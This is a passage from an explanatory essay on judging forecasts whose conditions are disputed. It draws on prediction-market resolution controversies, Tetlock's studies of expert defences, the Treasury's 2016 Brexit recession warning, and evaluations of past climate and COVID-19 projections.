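Some losing traders alleged that large token holders had rigged the vote. The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* found no proof of this, but noted that all UMA tokens were worth $95 million in total, much less than the trading volume on this question. That comparison exaggerates the danger, because trading volume counts a share again every time it changes hands, so less money depended on the ruling than the volume suggests. UMA's chief executive, Hart Lambur, replied that token holders want honest rulings because a manipulated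 system would make their tokens worthless.

The worry is still reasonable, because Liu and colleagues estimate that in 24 disputed markets the possible gain from a false ruling exceeded the stake needed to control the vote. They also describe a factually wrong ruling from March 2025, when UMA's voters accepted that Ukraine had agreed to a mineral deal with the United States, although no qualifying agreement existed. That market had about $7 million of trading. Nobody can similarly show that the suit ruling was wrong, because the contract did not define "suit".

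### Did Cardi B perform?

On 8 February 2026 the rapper Cardi B appeared in the musician Bad Bunny's Super Bowl halftime show, dancing and mouthing words among other celebrities. Kalshi and Polymarket both had contracts on who would "perform". Traders had exchanged about $47 million on Kalshi and just under $10 million on Polymarket across all possible performers. More than $5 million of the Polymarket total was on Cardi B.

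Event Horizon's *Did Cardi B 'Perform' During The Super Bowl Halftime Show?* (2026) found that Kalshi's rules conflicted. One clause listed dancing as a way of performing, while another excluded dancing on stage without singing or playing an instrument. Kalshi, however, told CBS News that the rules were clear and that the uncertainty was about whether Cardi B had actually been singing (*Dispute over Cardi B's Super Bowl cameo roils prediction markets*, 2026).

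Kalshi suspended trading and paid everyone the last price, 26 cents for each Yes contract and 74 cents for each No. One trader received $1,300 instead of the $5,000 that a Yes ruling would have brought, and complained to the federal regulator to recover the other $3,700. Voiding the market would instead have returned whatever each trader had paid. Kalshi's method also made the payouts depend on when trading stopped, and Event Horizon reports that the price was still moving more than half an hour after the show.

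Polymarket's contract required only that Cardi B perform "live and in person". The site later added a note that taking part without singing was enough, and some traders complained that it appeared only after the show. Someone challenged the initial Yes, but Accrue's *Will Cardi B perform during the Super Bowl LX halftime show?* shows a final Yes at 100 cents. On the other exchange, Yes was worth 26 cents for the same appearance.

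Polymarket Explorer's *Who will perform at the 2027 big game halftime show* lists a contract that defines dancing as "deliberate, rhythmic body movement" and excludes clapping. This definition would have settled the argument about Cardi B, but whether it will settle the next one depends on what someone does on stage.

### When the argument is about the condition

Both disputes were over outcomes, so a Yes or No ruling would always produce a winner, but a dispute over a condition can leave a forecast with no result. Suppose someone had given Ukraine a 0.6 chance of receiving new American air defences by September if Zelensky wore a suit before July, and a 0.3 chance if he didn't. Suppose the air defences then arrived.

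If the judges say he wore a suit, the forecaster gets a Brier penalty of (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. If they say he didn't, the penalty is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, and the 0.6 forecast goes unscored. If they can't decide, neither forecast is scored. A conditional warning usually includes only the "if yes" forecast, so it goes unscored whether the judges answer "no" or "we can't tell". That forecast would have been scored under the BBC's description of the outfit but not under UMA's vote.

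Whether a disputed condition counts as met can depend on which platform judges it. Before Venezuela's presidential election in July 2024, Polymarket wrote that it would rely primarily on official information, but that a consensus of credible reporting would also suffice. The government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner, while the opposition published more credible figures showing that Edmundo González had won. *Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* (2024) reports that Polymarket's question, with about $6 million bet on it, resolved to González. Metaculus had similar wording and ruled for Maduro. The condition in a warning that began "if Maduro wins the election" would have been met under Metaculus's ruling, but the warning would have been void under Polymarket's.

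Commenters on *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* describe two disputes on Manifold over conditions that nobody had written down. One market asked whether a horse called Forte would win the 2023 Kentucky Derby, and Forte was withdrawn on the morning of the race. One user argued that most people had understood the question as "will Forte win if it runs?", so the market should have been void, as is usual in horse racing. Another thought the answer was clearly No. The market price estimates P(win | run) under the first reading and P(run and win) under the second, and a trader could sensibly give very different prices for the two.

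The other market listed possible winners of the 2024 US presidential election. When Joe Biden withdrew, the market's author was inactive and nobody could add Kamala Harris to the list. Some people wanted the moderators to void the market whoever won. The moderators decided to void it only if Harris won, in effect adding the condition "if the winner is on the list".

Under that rule, someone who bet on Donald Trump would collect if he won and get a refund if Harris did. Suppose each had a 49.5 per cent chance, leaving 1 per cent for everyone else. A fair price for the Trump contract would then be 0.495/(0.495 + 0.01), or about 98 cents. Anyone who read that price as a forecast of the election would put Trump's chance of winning at 98 per cent instead of 49.5 per cent.

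### Why a refund isn't neutral

The post about voiding on Manifold argues that voiding a market and refunding everyone often takes sides, even though it looks neutral, and should be a last resort. Suppose a trader buys a contract at 20 cents and sells it at 60 after good news, earning 40 cents for having been right early. If the platform voids the market a month later, it takes the 40 cents back.

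Refunds can also hurt people who trade on several platforms. Suppose an event trades at 70 cents on one platform and 80 on another. A trader can buy Yes on the first for 70 cents and No on the second for 20, and expect to collect a dollar whether or not the event occurs. But if the first platform voids its market and the event occurs, the trader gets the 70 cents back and loses the 20 cents spent on No. This kind of trading helps keep prices consistent across platforms, and the risk of a void market discourages it.

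The most serious problem arises when a refund is more likely under one outcome than another. The Manifold post describes a hypothetical person who creates a market on whether aliens will arrive by Christmas and bets everything on Yes. If aliens land, the creator collects the winnings. If they don't, the creator points out that the question never specified extraterrestrials, starts a debate about fairness, and then refunds everyone. An ordinary trader who notices an ambiguity can try something similar by saying nothing, betting on the side with the larger payout, and demanding a refund if the ruling goes the other way.

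The post's rule of thumb is that voiding may be fair if the ambiguity was equally likely to come up under every outcome. Conditional warnings often fail this test. A warner who says "the condition was never properly met" only when nothing bad happens can be scored right but never wrong, like the person who wrote the alien market. A critic can do the same by disputing that the condition was met only after a disaster.

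*Ambiguity in Prediction Market Resolution is Still Harmful* adds that unclear rulings are most likely on controversial events, where a trusted answer would be most useful. In the discussion below it, one commenter guessed that a third of the AI questions on Metaculus and two thirds of those on Manifold were significantly ambiguous, compared with fewer than 5 per cent of Polymarket's questions ending in dispute. These figures are one person's impressions from 2024, but it is plausible that AI questions cause more trouble, since people agree more easily on who won a match than on what an AI system can do.

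### Rulings made after the outcome is known

The bias can be large even if the judges are sincere. Suppose the condition was met in every case and the true chance of catastrophe was 0.3. The judges always find the condition met after a catastrophe, but after a quiet period the same kind of evidence convinces them only a quarter of the time.

As with the missing spillways that inspectors seldom found unless the dam failed, catastrophe then follows 63 per cent of the conditions recorded as met. In general, if q is the true risk, and the judges find the condition met with probability a after a catastrophe and b after a quiet period, the recorded rate is

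qa / [qa + (1 − q)b].

The table shows what happens as judges become more reluctant to say "met" after a quiet period, with a fixed at 1.

| Quiet cases in which judges say "met" | Recorded rate if the true risk is 0.3 | Recorded rate if the true risk is 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 1% |
| 25% | 63% | 4% |
| 5% | 90% | 17% |
| None | 100% | 100% |

In the last row, the warning is true by definition, and the record looks the same whether the danger was large or tiny. Judges' decisions can also make the risk look too small. If they accept that the condition was met in every case without a catastrophe but in only a quarter of the cases with one, a true risk of 0.3 appears as 0.075/0.775, or about 10 per cent.

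The best protection is to rule on the condition before the outcome occurs. A panel could inspect the spillway when the builders finish it and record whether it is adequate, years before a flood tests it. If the dispute arises only after the outcome, judges could work only from records up to the day the condition was supposed to be met.

Language models might help judge disputed conditions, since it is easier to hide the outcome from a model than from a person who reads the news, at least if the model's training data also stops before the outcome. Hall proposes that each contract specify an exact model and prompt before trading starts, so that nobody can later choose a judge that favors them. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* proposes using models as a middle layer, with people deciding the truly ambiguous cases.

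Wen and colleagues tested models from 2025 on 259 settled Polymarket disputes, instructing them to search only for information available before UMA's decision. The best model matched UMA's ruling in 232 cases, or 90 per cent. This measures agreement with the voters, so a model that repeated their mistakes would score higher. The result is good evidence that models can follow a set of rules and incomplete evidence, but little evidence of whether they would be right about a suit.

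The same models could barely predict from a question's wording whether it would end in a dispute. The best was right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Wen and colleagues conclude that clear wording is not decisive in preventing disputes. A simpler explanation for much of this result is that over half of UMA's votes concern premature proposals, which can happen however clearly a question is worded. Clear wording could still prevent many of the disputes that matter for a conditional warning.

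### Grading the doubt

Judges can state a probability, c, that the condition was met and weight the evidence by c, rather than ruling the condition "met" or "void". The Manifold post recommends something similar for unclear outcomes, such as settling a market at 75 per cent Yes.

Suppose a bold warner gives catastrophe a probability w if the condition is met, and a critic gives it a probability k. Assume for now that catastrophe can't happen otherwise. On the warner's view, a quiet period can come about in two ways. Either the condition was met and the catastrophe failed to follow, with probability c(1 − w), or the condition was not met, with probability 1 − c. These add up to 1 − cw. The critic's figure is 1 − ck by the same reasoning, so the likelihood ratio, which shows how well the warner predicted the quiet compared with the critic, is

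(1 − cw) / (1 − ck).

With w = 0.9 and k = 0.01, a neutral observer who starts out evenly divided between the two should end up as follows.

| Probability that the condition was met (c) | Likelihood ratio after a quiet period | Observer's new probability that the warner is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 9% |
| 0.1 | 0.91 | 48% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |

The quiet period counts heavily against the warner if the condition was certainly met, but only slightly if there was a one-in-ten chance that it was met, which seems right. Voiding the warning would have discarded that small amount of evidence, and ruling the condition "met" would have greatly exaggerated it.

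The formula also assumes that the warner and the critic accept the same c, and that the whole period covered by the warning has passed. Allowing for some risk without the condition changes the result little if the period was quiet, but a lot if a catastrophe occurred. If catastrophe is impossible without the condition, a catastrophe proves that the condition was met and favours the warner by 0.9/0.01 = 90 to 1, however small c was. If both sides instead put the risk without the condition at 0.01, and c is 0.1, the ratio is only 0.099/0.01, or about 10 to 1.

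The judges must also settle on c without using the outcome, and even an honest warner can break this rule without noticing. Suppose c was 0.5 beforehand. Someone who believes w = 0.9 should take a quiet period as a sign that the condition probably wasn't met, and lower c to 0.05/0.55 = 0.09. That inference is correct on the warner's own view. But the formula needs the original 0.5, which gives a ratio of 0.55. Using 0.09 gives 0.92, because the quiet period has been used to reduce its own weight as evidence against the warning.

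Evidence from quiet periods accumulates if the doubts about whether the condition was met are independent from one period to the next. Ten periods with c = 0.1 give a combined ratio of 0.91¹⁰ = 0.39, and about twenty-five count as much as one clear test. If the doubt is the same each time, for example because nobody has agreed what "adequate" means, the condition was met either in all ten periods or in none. The combined ratio then stays between 0.9 and 0.91, however many quiet periods there are. A critic would then do better to get the definition settled than to wait for more quiet years.

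A platform could also multiply the penalty for the conditional forecast by c. Like any other weight, c would preserve the incentive for honesty only if it did not depend on the outcome.

It is less clear where c should come from. One option is Kalshi's last price of 26 cents, which would give a ratio of 0.77 in the example above. But Hall points out that prices in a disputed market mix the chance that something happened with traders' guesses about how the judges will rule. Vote shares are no better, since the 5 per cent of UMA's voting power that went to Yes doesn't mean there was a 5 per cent chance that Zelensky wore a suit.

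In some disputes, there may be no fact about whether the condition was met, so c would not be the probability of anything. Liu and colleagues propose fining voters who are later found to be wrong, but they exclude ambiguous questions because these have no correct answer. The same problem arises if a small spillway can carry away moderate floods but not large ones, which is different from having a 50 per cent chance of being fully adequate. An engineer who put the risk at 0.3 with no new spillway might put it at 0.15 with this one. The owners could ask both the engineer and the critic for new forecasts as soon as they see what the builders have made, and score those without anyone deciding whether the spillway is adequate.

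## How do experts use unmet conditions to defend failed forecasts?

Suppose the owners raise the dam exactly as the engineer described, and it stands for ten years. The engineer can still say that the reservoir was never really full, that the dam came close to failing, or that it will fail in year twelve. Any of these might be true. The psychologist Philip Tetlock studied how experts on world politics use such explanations when their forecasts fail.

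### Forecasts about three countries

In the second study of *Close-Call Counterfactuals and Belief-System Defenses* (1998), Tetlock asked experts to forecast the futures of the Soviet Union, South Africa and Canada. The forecasts were conditional on the same underlying political forces staying influential. In 1988, for example, some experts predicted that the Soviet Communist Party would become more authoritarian over the next five years. Others expected white minority rule in South Africa to continue or become harsher.

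Tetlock interviewed the experts again years later, after the outcomes were known. They rated how sound their original reading of the situation had been, on a nine-point scale where 9 meant maximum confidence. They also rated whether the condition behind the forecast had been "fairly satisfied". Depending on the country, experts whose forecasts had come true rated their original reading 6.5 to 7.6 on average, compared with 6.3 to 7.1 for those whose forecasts had failed.

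Some loss of confidence would have been reasonable. Suppose an expert is 70 per cent sure of a theory that gives a Soviet crackdown a 0.8 chance, while the rival theory gives it a 0.3 chance. If the crackdown comes, the expert should become 0.56/(0.56 + 0.09) = 86 per cent sure of the theory. If it doesn't, the expert's confidence should fall to 0.14/(0.14 + 0.21) = 40 per cent. Tetlock's ratings weren't probabilities, so they can't be compared directly with these figures, but such similar ratings suggest that the experts learned very little from failure.

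If the underlying forces really had changed, the forecasts would be void and the ratings would make sense. But the forces would have had to change mainly for the experts who were wrong. That is possible, since different experts had different forces in mind, but it is suspicious when forecasters also judge whether the condition was met.

Tetlock also measured the experts' need for closure, which is a preference for simple, definite explanations and a reluctance to reconsider them. Experts with a high need for closure tended to defend their failed forecasts the most.

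### Four defences

One common defence was that background conditions had changed. An expert who had predicted that rapid privatisation would cause a surge of growth could say it would have, had the government also kept to a prudent monetary policy. A similar defence, which Tetlock listed separately in a 1999 paper, is that the condition itself was never properly met, as when an expert says the country never tried "real" shock therapy. The engineer with the half-empty reservoir uses the first defence, and the engineer who calls the small spillway inadequate uses the second.

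Another defence was that the predicted outcome almost happened. Experts who had expected a more authoritarian Soviet Union pointed out that the hardliners' 1991 coup nearly succeeded. Those who had expected white rule to survive in South Africa said it might well have survived without two exceptional leaders, F. W. de Klerk and Nelson Mandela. Someone who had expected Quebec to leave Canada could cite the 1995 referendum, which the separatists lost by about one percentage point.

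A near miss is evidence, but usually against someone who thought the outcome almost impossible. The failed coup counts against a critic who gave a crackdown a 1 per cent chance, but it does much less to show that 80 per cent was a better forecast than 30. Experts also applied the near-miss argument unevenly, hence the subtitle of Tetlock's paper, *I Was Not Almost Wrong But I Was Almost Right*. In his other study, he gave them what-ifs about the past that threatened their favourite theories, such as Germany winning the Battle of Britain by continuing to attack British airfields. Experts committed to the theory were more sceptical of these, and most often replied that the change would have made little difference in the end.

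Experts also said that only the timing was off, and that the predicted outcome would still come. This can be reasonable, but each missed deadline should count against the expert. An expert who keeps extending the deadline without accepting this is no longer making a forecast. Suppose an expert gives a regime an 80 per cent chance of collapsing within five years, and a critic gives it 10 per cent. If the regime survives the five years, the evidence favours the critic by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5 to 1. If the expert then extends the deadline by five years, both keep their yearly risk estimates, and the regime survives again, the ratio rises to about 20 to 1.

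The last defence was that forecasting is unimportant because politics is so unpredictable that one failure shouldn't count against a theory. By that reasoning, one success shouldn't count in its favour either, yet the experts whose forecasts came true credited their sound reading of the basic forces.

Tetlock said that any of these defences might be right in a particular case, but he found signs of bias. Experts who had been more confident at the start were more likely to defend themselves afterwards. Experts who didn't rely on the defences lowered their confidence, while those who relied on them heavily tended not to. This second finding is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because an expert whose condition really had not been met would have a good defence and no reason to lower their confidence.

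Tetlock's 2005 book, *Expert Political Judgment*, reports how far experts changed their beliefs when a result surprised them. The project ran for almost twenty years and, as Collins summarises it in *Expert Political judgment*, placed experts on a scale from "hedgehogs", who apply one big idea everywhere, to "foxes", who combine many smaller ones. Foxes changed their beliefs by about 59 per cent of the amount that probability theory required, and hedgehogs by 19 per cent. In the Soviet example, where the expert should drop from 70 per cent to 40, a typical fox would drop to about 52 and a typical hedgehog only to 64.

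In some exercises, hedgehogs even revised their beliefs in the wrong direction. Many experts also remembered giving the actual outcome a higher probability than they had at the time, so they had less reason to think they had been wrong. Writing the forecast down prevents that mistake, but its conditions can still be vague.

### The recession that didn't come

On 23 May 2016, a month before Britain's referendum on leaving the European Union, the country's finance ministry published *The immediate economic impact of leaving the EU* (HM Treasury, 2016), which covered the two years from July 2016. In the milder of its two scenarios, a vote to leave would cause four quarters of falling output. After two years, the economy would be 3.6 per cent smaller than after a vote to remain, and unemployment would be about 500,000 higher. In the severe scenario, the economy would be 6 per cent smaller and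 unemployment about 800,000 higher.

The country voted to leave, and there was no recession. Euronews' *Have economists' Brexit forecasts been too negative* (2017) reported that growth had stayed at a healthy 0.6 per cent. The National Audit Office's *HM Treasury's economic analysis in the lead-up to the referendum* (2017) found that the pound had fallen by 13 per cent in a year, close to the 12 per cent in the Treasury's milder scenario, but that output and employment were very different from what the Treasury had expected. Ten years after the vote, Mould's *10 years on, how accurate were the Treasury's worst-case scenarios for Brexit?* called the recession the Treasury's widest miss. The economy had mostly grown faster than the official forecast made before the referendum.

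An early defence was that the condition hadn't occurred yet. The Conversation's *Brexit 100 days on and where's the economic armageddon* argued that Britain was still in the EU and that the serious forecasts were about the years from 2020 to 2030. This defence is fair for the Treasury's April 2016 report, which made forecasts fifteen years ahead. It doesn't work for the Treasury's May report, because the condition there was the vote itself and the two-year forecast period began straight afterwards.

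The stronger defence is that some of the background assumptions failed. The Treasury had stated several of them in the report.

| What the Treasury assumed | What happened |
|---|---|
| The government would start the formal process of leaving, under Article 50 of the EU treaty, straight away | It waited until 29 March 2017, nine months after the vote |
| The Bank of England would keep its interest rate unchanged | It cut the rate from 0.5 to 0.25 per cent on 4 August 2016 |
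| Neither the Bank nor the government would need to step in to protect the financial system | The Bank immediately offered lenders £250 billion in case their usual funding dried up |
| Tax and spending plans would stay the same, apart from automatic effects such as higher benefit payments | A new government changed its economic policy |

The Bank also expanded its bond-buying programme by £60 billion, agreed to buy up to £10 billion of company bonds, and set up a scheme that could support £100 billion of lending. *Short and long term forecasts*, by the pro-EU campaign group London4Europe, compared these measures to taking an umbrella after hearing a forecast of rain. The comparison is fair only if the forecast described what would happen without such measures. The chancellor, George Osborne, wrote in the report's foreword that the shock "would push our economy into a recession", with no mention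 of what the Bank might do.

The Treasury later told the National Audit Office that its analysis was not a forecast, because it compared leaving with remaining and deliberately left out any policy response. The report had already said that it was using scenarios rather than trying to forecast the economy. But the report's summary also said that a recession "would be expected to follow even in the more cautious scenario", which is a forecast in any ordinary sense. The National Audit Office noted that Osborne's foreword had called the findings "economic facts" and that the summary did not prominently mention uncertainty.

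Critics rejected the defence. City A.M.'s *2016*, a post-mortem on the year's economic forecasting, complained of an astonishing lack of humility. It disagreed with the journalist David Smith, who had said the Treasury was wrong because it hadn't allowed for what the Bank might do. *Making Astrology Look Respectable*, an academic critique, dismissed both Treasury reports and repeated the verdict five years later.

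Andrew Lilico, in *The Spectator*, had a more specific complaint. In the milder recession, output fell by 0.1 per cent in each of four quarters. If it had instead fallen by 0.2 per cent in the first and third quarters and stayed level in the other two, the total loss would have been the same, but nobody would have called it a recession, which is usually defined as two consecutive quarters of falling output. Statisticians also can't measure output to the nearest 0.1 per cent.

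Lilico was right that "recession" was a poor choice of outcome. If output had grown by 0.1 per cent a quarter, there would have been no recession, but the Treasury's growth forecast would have been nearly right. The official forecast for the first quarter after the vote had been growth of 0.5 per cent, and the Treasury expected the vote to turn that into a fall of 0.1 per cent. Output actually grew by 0.6 per cent, a much larger miss. For the vote to have done the 0.6 points of damage the Treasury expected, the economy would otherwise have had to grow by about 1.2 per cent that quarter, more than twice the official forecast.

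### Was only the timing off?

The economy may still have suffered later. Bloom, Bunn and colleagues (2025), in *The Economic Impact of Brexit*, estimate that by the end of 2025 Brexit had made Britain's economy 6 to 8 per cent smaller than it would have been, and that the damage grew steadily. Leiser (2026), in *Brexit Forecasting Note*, concludes that economists' forecasts from before the referendum were right about the direction and the rough size of the effect after five years, but wrong about the timing.

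This supports the April report, which predicted a loss of 6.2 per cent after fifteen years if Britain negotiated a trade agreement with the EU. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the loss reached about that size in less than ten years. But Jessop disputes their estimate in *What the NBER gets wrong on the 'Economic Impact of Brexit'*. He accepts that Brexit probably had some cost but thinks their paper is almost entirely wrong about how much.

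Even if Bloom and colleagues are right, their findings do little to support the May report, which was about timing. Leiser describes the effects as largely invisible in 2017 and 2018, a period that covers most of the two years in the Treasury's forecast. Other forecasters had been more cautious about the short term. The National Audit Office compared the Treasury with three other organisations and found that the Treasury predicted the largest losses, even though the other forecasts covered losses up to 2020.

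### Explanations that do other work

Philosophers of science have a similar problem with laws that hold only "other things being equal", or *ceteris paribus*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* describes the worry that such laws are either false or trivial. For example, "raising prices reduces sales" is false if it allows no exceptions, but trivially true if every case where sales don't fall counts as an exception.

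Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed a solution in 1995. Roughly, a law of this kind has real content if every exception to it has an independent explanation, meaning that whatever interfered also explains something besides the law's failure. If sales rise after a price increase because a competitor's factory burned down, the fire also explains the insurance claim and the competitor's empty shelves. If the only evidence of interference is that sales rose, the seller has no independent explanation for the exception.

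The philosopher Gerhard Schurz replied in 2001 that almost any law still passes this test. One example is "other things being equal, a dam painted blue will fail", which is absurd because paint has nothing to do with whether dams fail. Most blue dams stand, but the law passes because engineers can explain each exception independently by the strength of the concrete and the height of the water. Schurz proved that a law linking nearly any pair of events can pass in this way, as long as the second event has causes that someone can identify independently. He also showed that Pietroski and Rey's account assumes determinism, so that every exception has a cause to be found. A forecaster who gives a probability doesn't need that assumption, because a 0.3 chance of failure already allows for the dam standing.

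A good defence needs an independent explanation, but that isn't enough. The interference must also have pushed in the right direction, and strongly enough to prevent the outcome. The defence is much stronger if the forecaster named the assumption beforehand, because forecasters can always find some change to blame afterwards.

The delay in triggering Article 50 easily passes the independence test. The date is a public fact, and it explains much besides the missing recession, including when Britain's two-year deadline for negotiations began. But the direction of the delay's effect is doubtful. The Treasury had written that uncertainty would be larger if leaving took longer, so the same delay could have explained a deeper recession. If the delay had only postponed the shock, the shock should have appeared after March 2017, when more than a year of the forecast period remained, but it didn't.

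The Bank's response is a better defence. The Treasury had stated the assumption, the Bank's actions are on record, and looser policy would normally support growth. Smith's version was too generous in one respect, because the Treasury hadn't overlooked the Bank. It assumed a fixed interest rate because it couldn't tell whether the Bank would raise or cut it. A weaker pound would push inflation up, while weaker demand would push it down. The Treasury also warned that a different assumption could make the result worse.

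It is harder to judge whether the response was large enough. In the milder scenario, the Treasury assumed that borrowing costs would rise by 0.7 percentage points for households and 1.3 for companies. A rate cut of 0.25 points, passed on in full, would offset about a third of the rise for households and a fifth of the rise for companies. The Bank's other measures would have added to this, and its readiness to act may have prevented some of the rise. The cut alone looks too small to turn a year of falling output into normal growth. A better answer would require rerunning the Treasury's model with the policies Britain actually adopted.

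London4Europe also says that the forecast overestimated consumers' foresight, but this explanation doesn't defend the forecast. The Treasury had expected households to cut their spending at once because they would foresee being poorer later. That reaction was one of the steps by which the vote was supposed to cause a recession, so it can't be treated as an unmet condition. If households didn't react that way, the forecast was wrong about how the economy works.

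The score depends on which reading is used. Suppose "would push our economy into a recession" meant a probability of 0.9. The Brier penalty is 0.81 if the vote was the whole condition, but the forecast is void if the condition also required the Bank to do nothing. The Treasury knew that the Bank would follow its own remit, so on the second reading the warning had little chance of being tested.

Voters also needed a forecast that accounted for how the central bank might respond. Suppose the chance of a recession after a vote to leave was 0.9 if the Bank did nothing and 0.3 if it helped, and the Bank was 90 per cent likely to help. The overall chance was then 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.36. If the Treasury had published that figure, its penalty would have been 0.13, and the Bank's rate cut would not have been a reason to void the forecast.

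## Can models show what would have happened had the condition held?

Rerunning the Treasury's May 2016 model with the policies Britain actually adopted would test the excuse that the forecast recession didn't happen because the Bank of England cut interest rates. If the model still produced a recession, it would have been wrong about the economy itself. A result close to the growth that followed would support the excuse.

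The owners of the dam could check their engineer in the same way. Suppose the 0.3 came from a written model that takes the reservoir's water level as an input. The owners raise the dam without a new spillway but keep the reservoir half empty, and at that water level the model gives a risk of 0.04. If the dam stands, the Brier penalty falls from 0.09 to 0.0016. If it fails, the penalty rises from 0.49 to 0.92, so always making the correction can hurt the engineer's score as well as help it. For the test to be fair, the engineer must change only the water level, using the recorded value.

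This grades the model on the condition that occurred. Its estimate of what a full reservoir would have done is reliable only if the model also works for full reservoirs, which nobody has observed.

### Old climate projections

Climate scientists have graded their old models in this way. A projection of global temperature depends on physics and on future greenhouse gas emissions, which climate scientists have no special ability to predict. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) compared 17 projections from 1970 to 2001 with the temperatures that followed, up to 2017 at the latest.

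They made the comparison twice. The simple version used the rate of warming. The adjusted version used the amount of warming per unit of radiative forcing, which measures how far greenhouse gases and other influences push the Earth's energy budget out of balance, in watts per square metre. They multiplied this ratio by 3.7, the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide:

implied warming per doubling = 3.7 × (change in temperature) / (change in forcing).

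If the temperature rises by 0.5°C while forcing rises by 1 watt per square metre, the implied warming from a doubling of CO2, which adds about 3.7 watts per square metre, is 1.85°C. A model that projected too much warming only because its users assumed too much forcing can still get this number right.

In the simple comparison, 10 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations, meaning that the 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference included zero. In the adjusted comparison, 14 were. Five projections went from failing to passing, and one, by Mitchell in 1970, went from passing to failing. Like several models of its time, Mitchell's ignored the years the oceans take to warm, which made it too sensitive. It also left out every greenhouse gas except carbon dioxide, which made its forcing rise too slowly. The two errors roughly cancelled, so its projected temperatures closely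 matched observations in the simple comparison.

The adjustment can therefore show that an accurate forecast was lucky, as well as that an inaccurate one was unlucky. Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, which is 1 for a perfect match and below 0 for anything worse than projecting no change. The average was 0.69 both before and after the adjustment. The researchers concluded on RealClimate (2019) that current models are probably right "for mostly the right reasons". Mitchell's projection is a good example of one that was right partly for the wrong reasons.

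The most famous of these projections came from James Hansen and colleagues at NASA in 1988 and featured in testimony to the US Congress. Scenario A assumed very high emissions, and Scenario C assumed drastic cuts. Hansen called Scenario B "perhaps the most plausible".

| Hansen's scenario | Assumed growth in forcing | Skill on temperature alone | Skill after adjusting for forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
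| A | 97% faster than the estimate of what happened | 0.38 | 0.81 |
| B | 27% faster | 0.48 | 0.79 |
| C | Roughly no growth after 2000 | 0.66 | 0.28 |

Scenario B overstated the warming by about 54 per cent. Hausfather and colleagues attribute much of this to excess forcing, particularly from methane and halocarbons, a group of gases that includes the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in spray cans and refrigerators. The forcing was about 27 per cent too high, which explains about half of the error if warming is proportional to forcing. The model was still about 21 per cent too warm per unit of forcing (1.54 divided by 1.27). Part of this remainder arises because the models report air temperature everywhere while the observations use water temperature over the oceans, which lowers the observed trend by about 7 per cent. The rest is within the uncertainty, so Scenario B passes, though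 it was probably still a little too warm.

Scenario C came from the same model as the other two but failed the adjusted test. The oceans keep warming for decades after forcing stops rising, so a scenario with flat forcing shows a lot of warming for little extra forcing. Dividing warming by the change in forcing works only if the assumed path was reasonably close to the real one. Otherwise, someone has to run the old model again with the real emissions.

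The adjustment may also be too generous. McKitrick (2020), a critic of the evaluation, describes a submodel that turns emissions into concentrations of gases in the air, and then into forcing. Only the emissions depend on human choices, but the adjustment removes errors at every step from the score. Most of the old projections overestimated future carbon dioxide concentrations. The adjusted score is the same whether people emitted less than the modellers assumed or the oceans and forests absorbed more, although misjudging the absorption would be a scientific error.

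Even so, the independent evidence for these models is strong. The scientists published their projections before the temperatures occurred, so they couldn't have tuned the models to match them, as modellers sometimes do with past temperatures. The estimates of actual forcing came from later work, and Hausfather and colleagues used five separate temperature records. The evidence is strongest for gradual warming of the kind that occurred. It is much less useful for judging a warning that a certain level of warming would make an ice sheet collapse, because the test period contained no such collapse.

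### Choosing the scenario that came closest

For Covid-19, epidemiologists instead made projections under several conditions in advance, then graded those whose conditions came closest to what happened. From February 2021 to November 2022, the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub ran 16 rounds of projections, most with four scenarios. The four scenarios usually combined two levels of one uncertainty, such as high or low vaccine uptake, with two levels of another, such as how easily a new variant spreads. In each round, four to nine teams projected weekly cases, hospital admissions and deaths for the next 12 to 52 weeks. Howerton, Contamin and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, graded the 14 rounds that the Hub released.

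To choose what to grade, they dropped all the weeks after a variant that the scenarios had not anticipated passed 50 per cent prevalence nationally. On average, this happened 22 weeks into a round. For the remaining weeks, they compared each scenario's assumptions about vaccines and variants with later data and kept the closest scenario, or the closest two if the data didn't show which was closer. This left 292 scenario-weeks, 31 per cent of the total.

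Howerton and colleagues chose scenarios by their inputs rather than by how well the projections turned out, which is the right way to avoid bias. But a new variant tends to break a scenario's assumptions and cause a surge at the same time, so dropping the weeks after it arrived also removed many of the hardest weeks to predict. The researchers also found no good data on compliance with restrictions such as social distancing, so they had to treat every assumption about compliance as realistic.

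| | Cases | Hospital admissions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes inside the combined 95% range | 79% | 80% | 78% |
| Outcomes inside the typical single team's 95% range | 40% | 42% | 42% |
| Error relative to assuming no change | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.42 |
| Error relative to forecasts made four weeks ahead | 1.48 | 1.41 | 2.04 |

A 95 per cent range should contain the outcome 95 per cent of the time. The teams' combined projections came fairly close to that, but the typical single team's range missed the outcome more than half the time, even when the scenario roughly matched what happened. Anyone who relied on one team's projection for a scenario that never happened would probably have been far too confident.

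The error figures use a score that penalises ranges for being wide and for missing the outcome. The combined projections scored much better than assuming that the current level would continue, but worse than ordinary forecasts made four weeks ahead. The second comparison is somewhat unfair to the Hub, because those forecasts mostly used newer data. But Howerton and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the scenario afterwards may favour the Hub.

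If the models were well calibrated, the projections for the most realistic scenario should have been the most accurate. This was true in only 24 of 42 comparisons. In the others, the projections did better with less realistic assumptions or with the weeks after an unexpected variant included, so the models were sometimes right for the wrong reasons. They were also poor at predicting increases, which matters most for a warning. When cases, admissions or deaths rose, the combined projection had indicated a rise only 24 per cent of the time.

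The models did worst with the Delta variant in 2021. The scenarios had the right range for how easily Delta spread, but the models missed the timing and size of the wave. Howerton and colleagues suggest that vaccine protection faded faster than the teams expected and that people changed their behaviour when cases were low. The teams did much better with the first Omicron wave, where early data from South Africa helped them set their assumptions.

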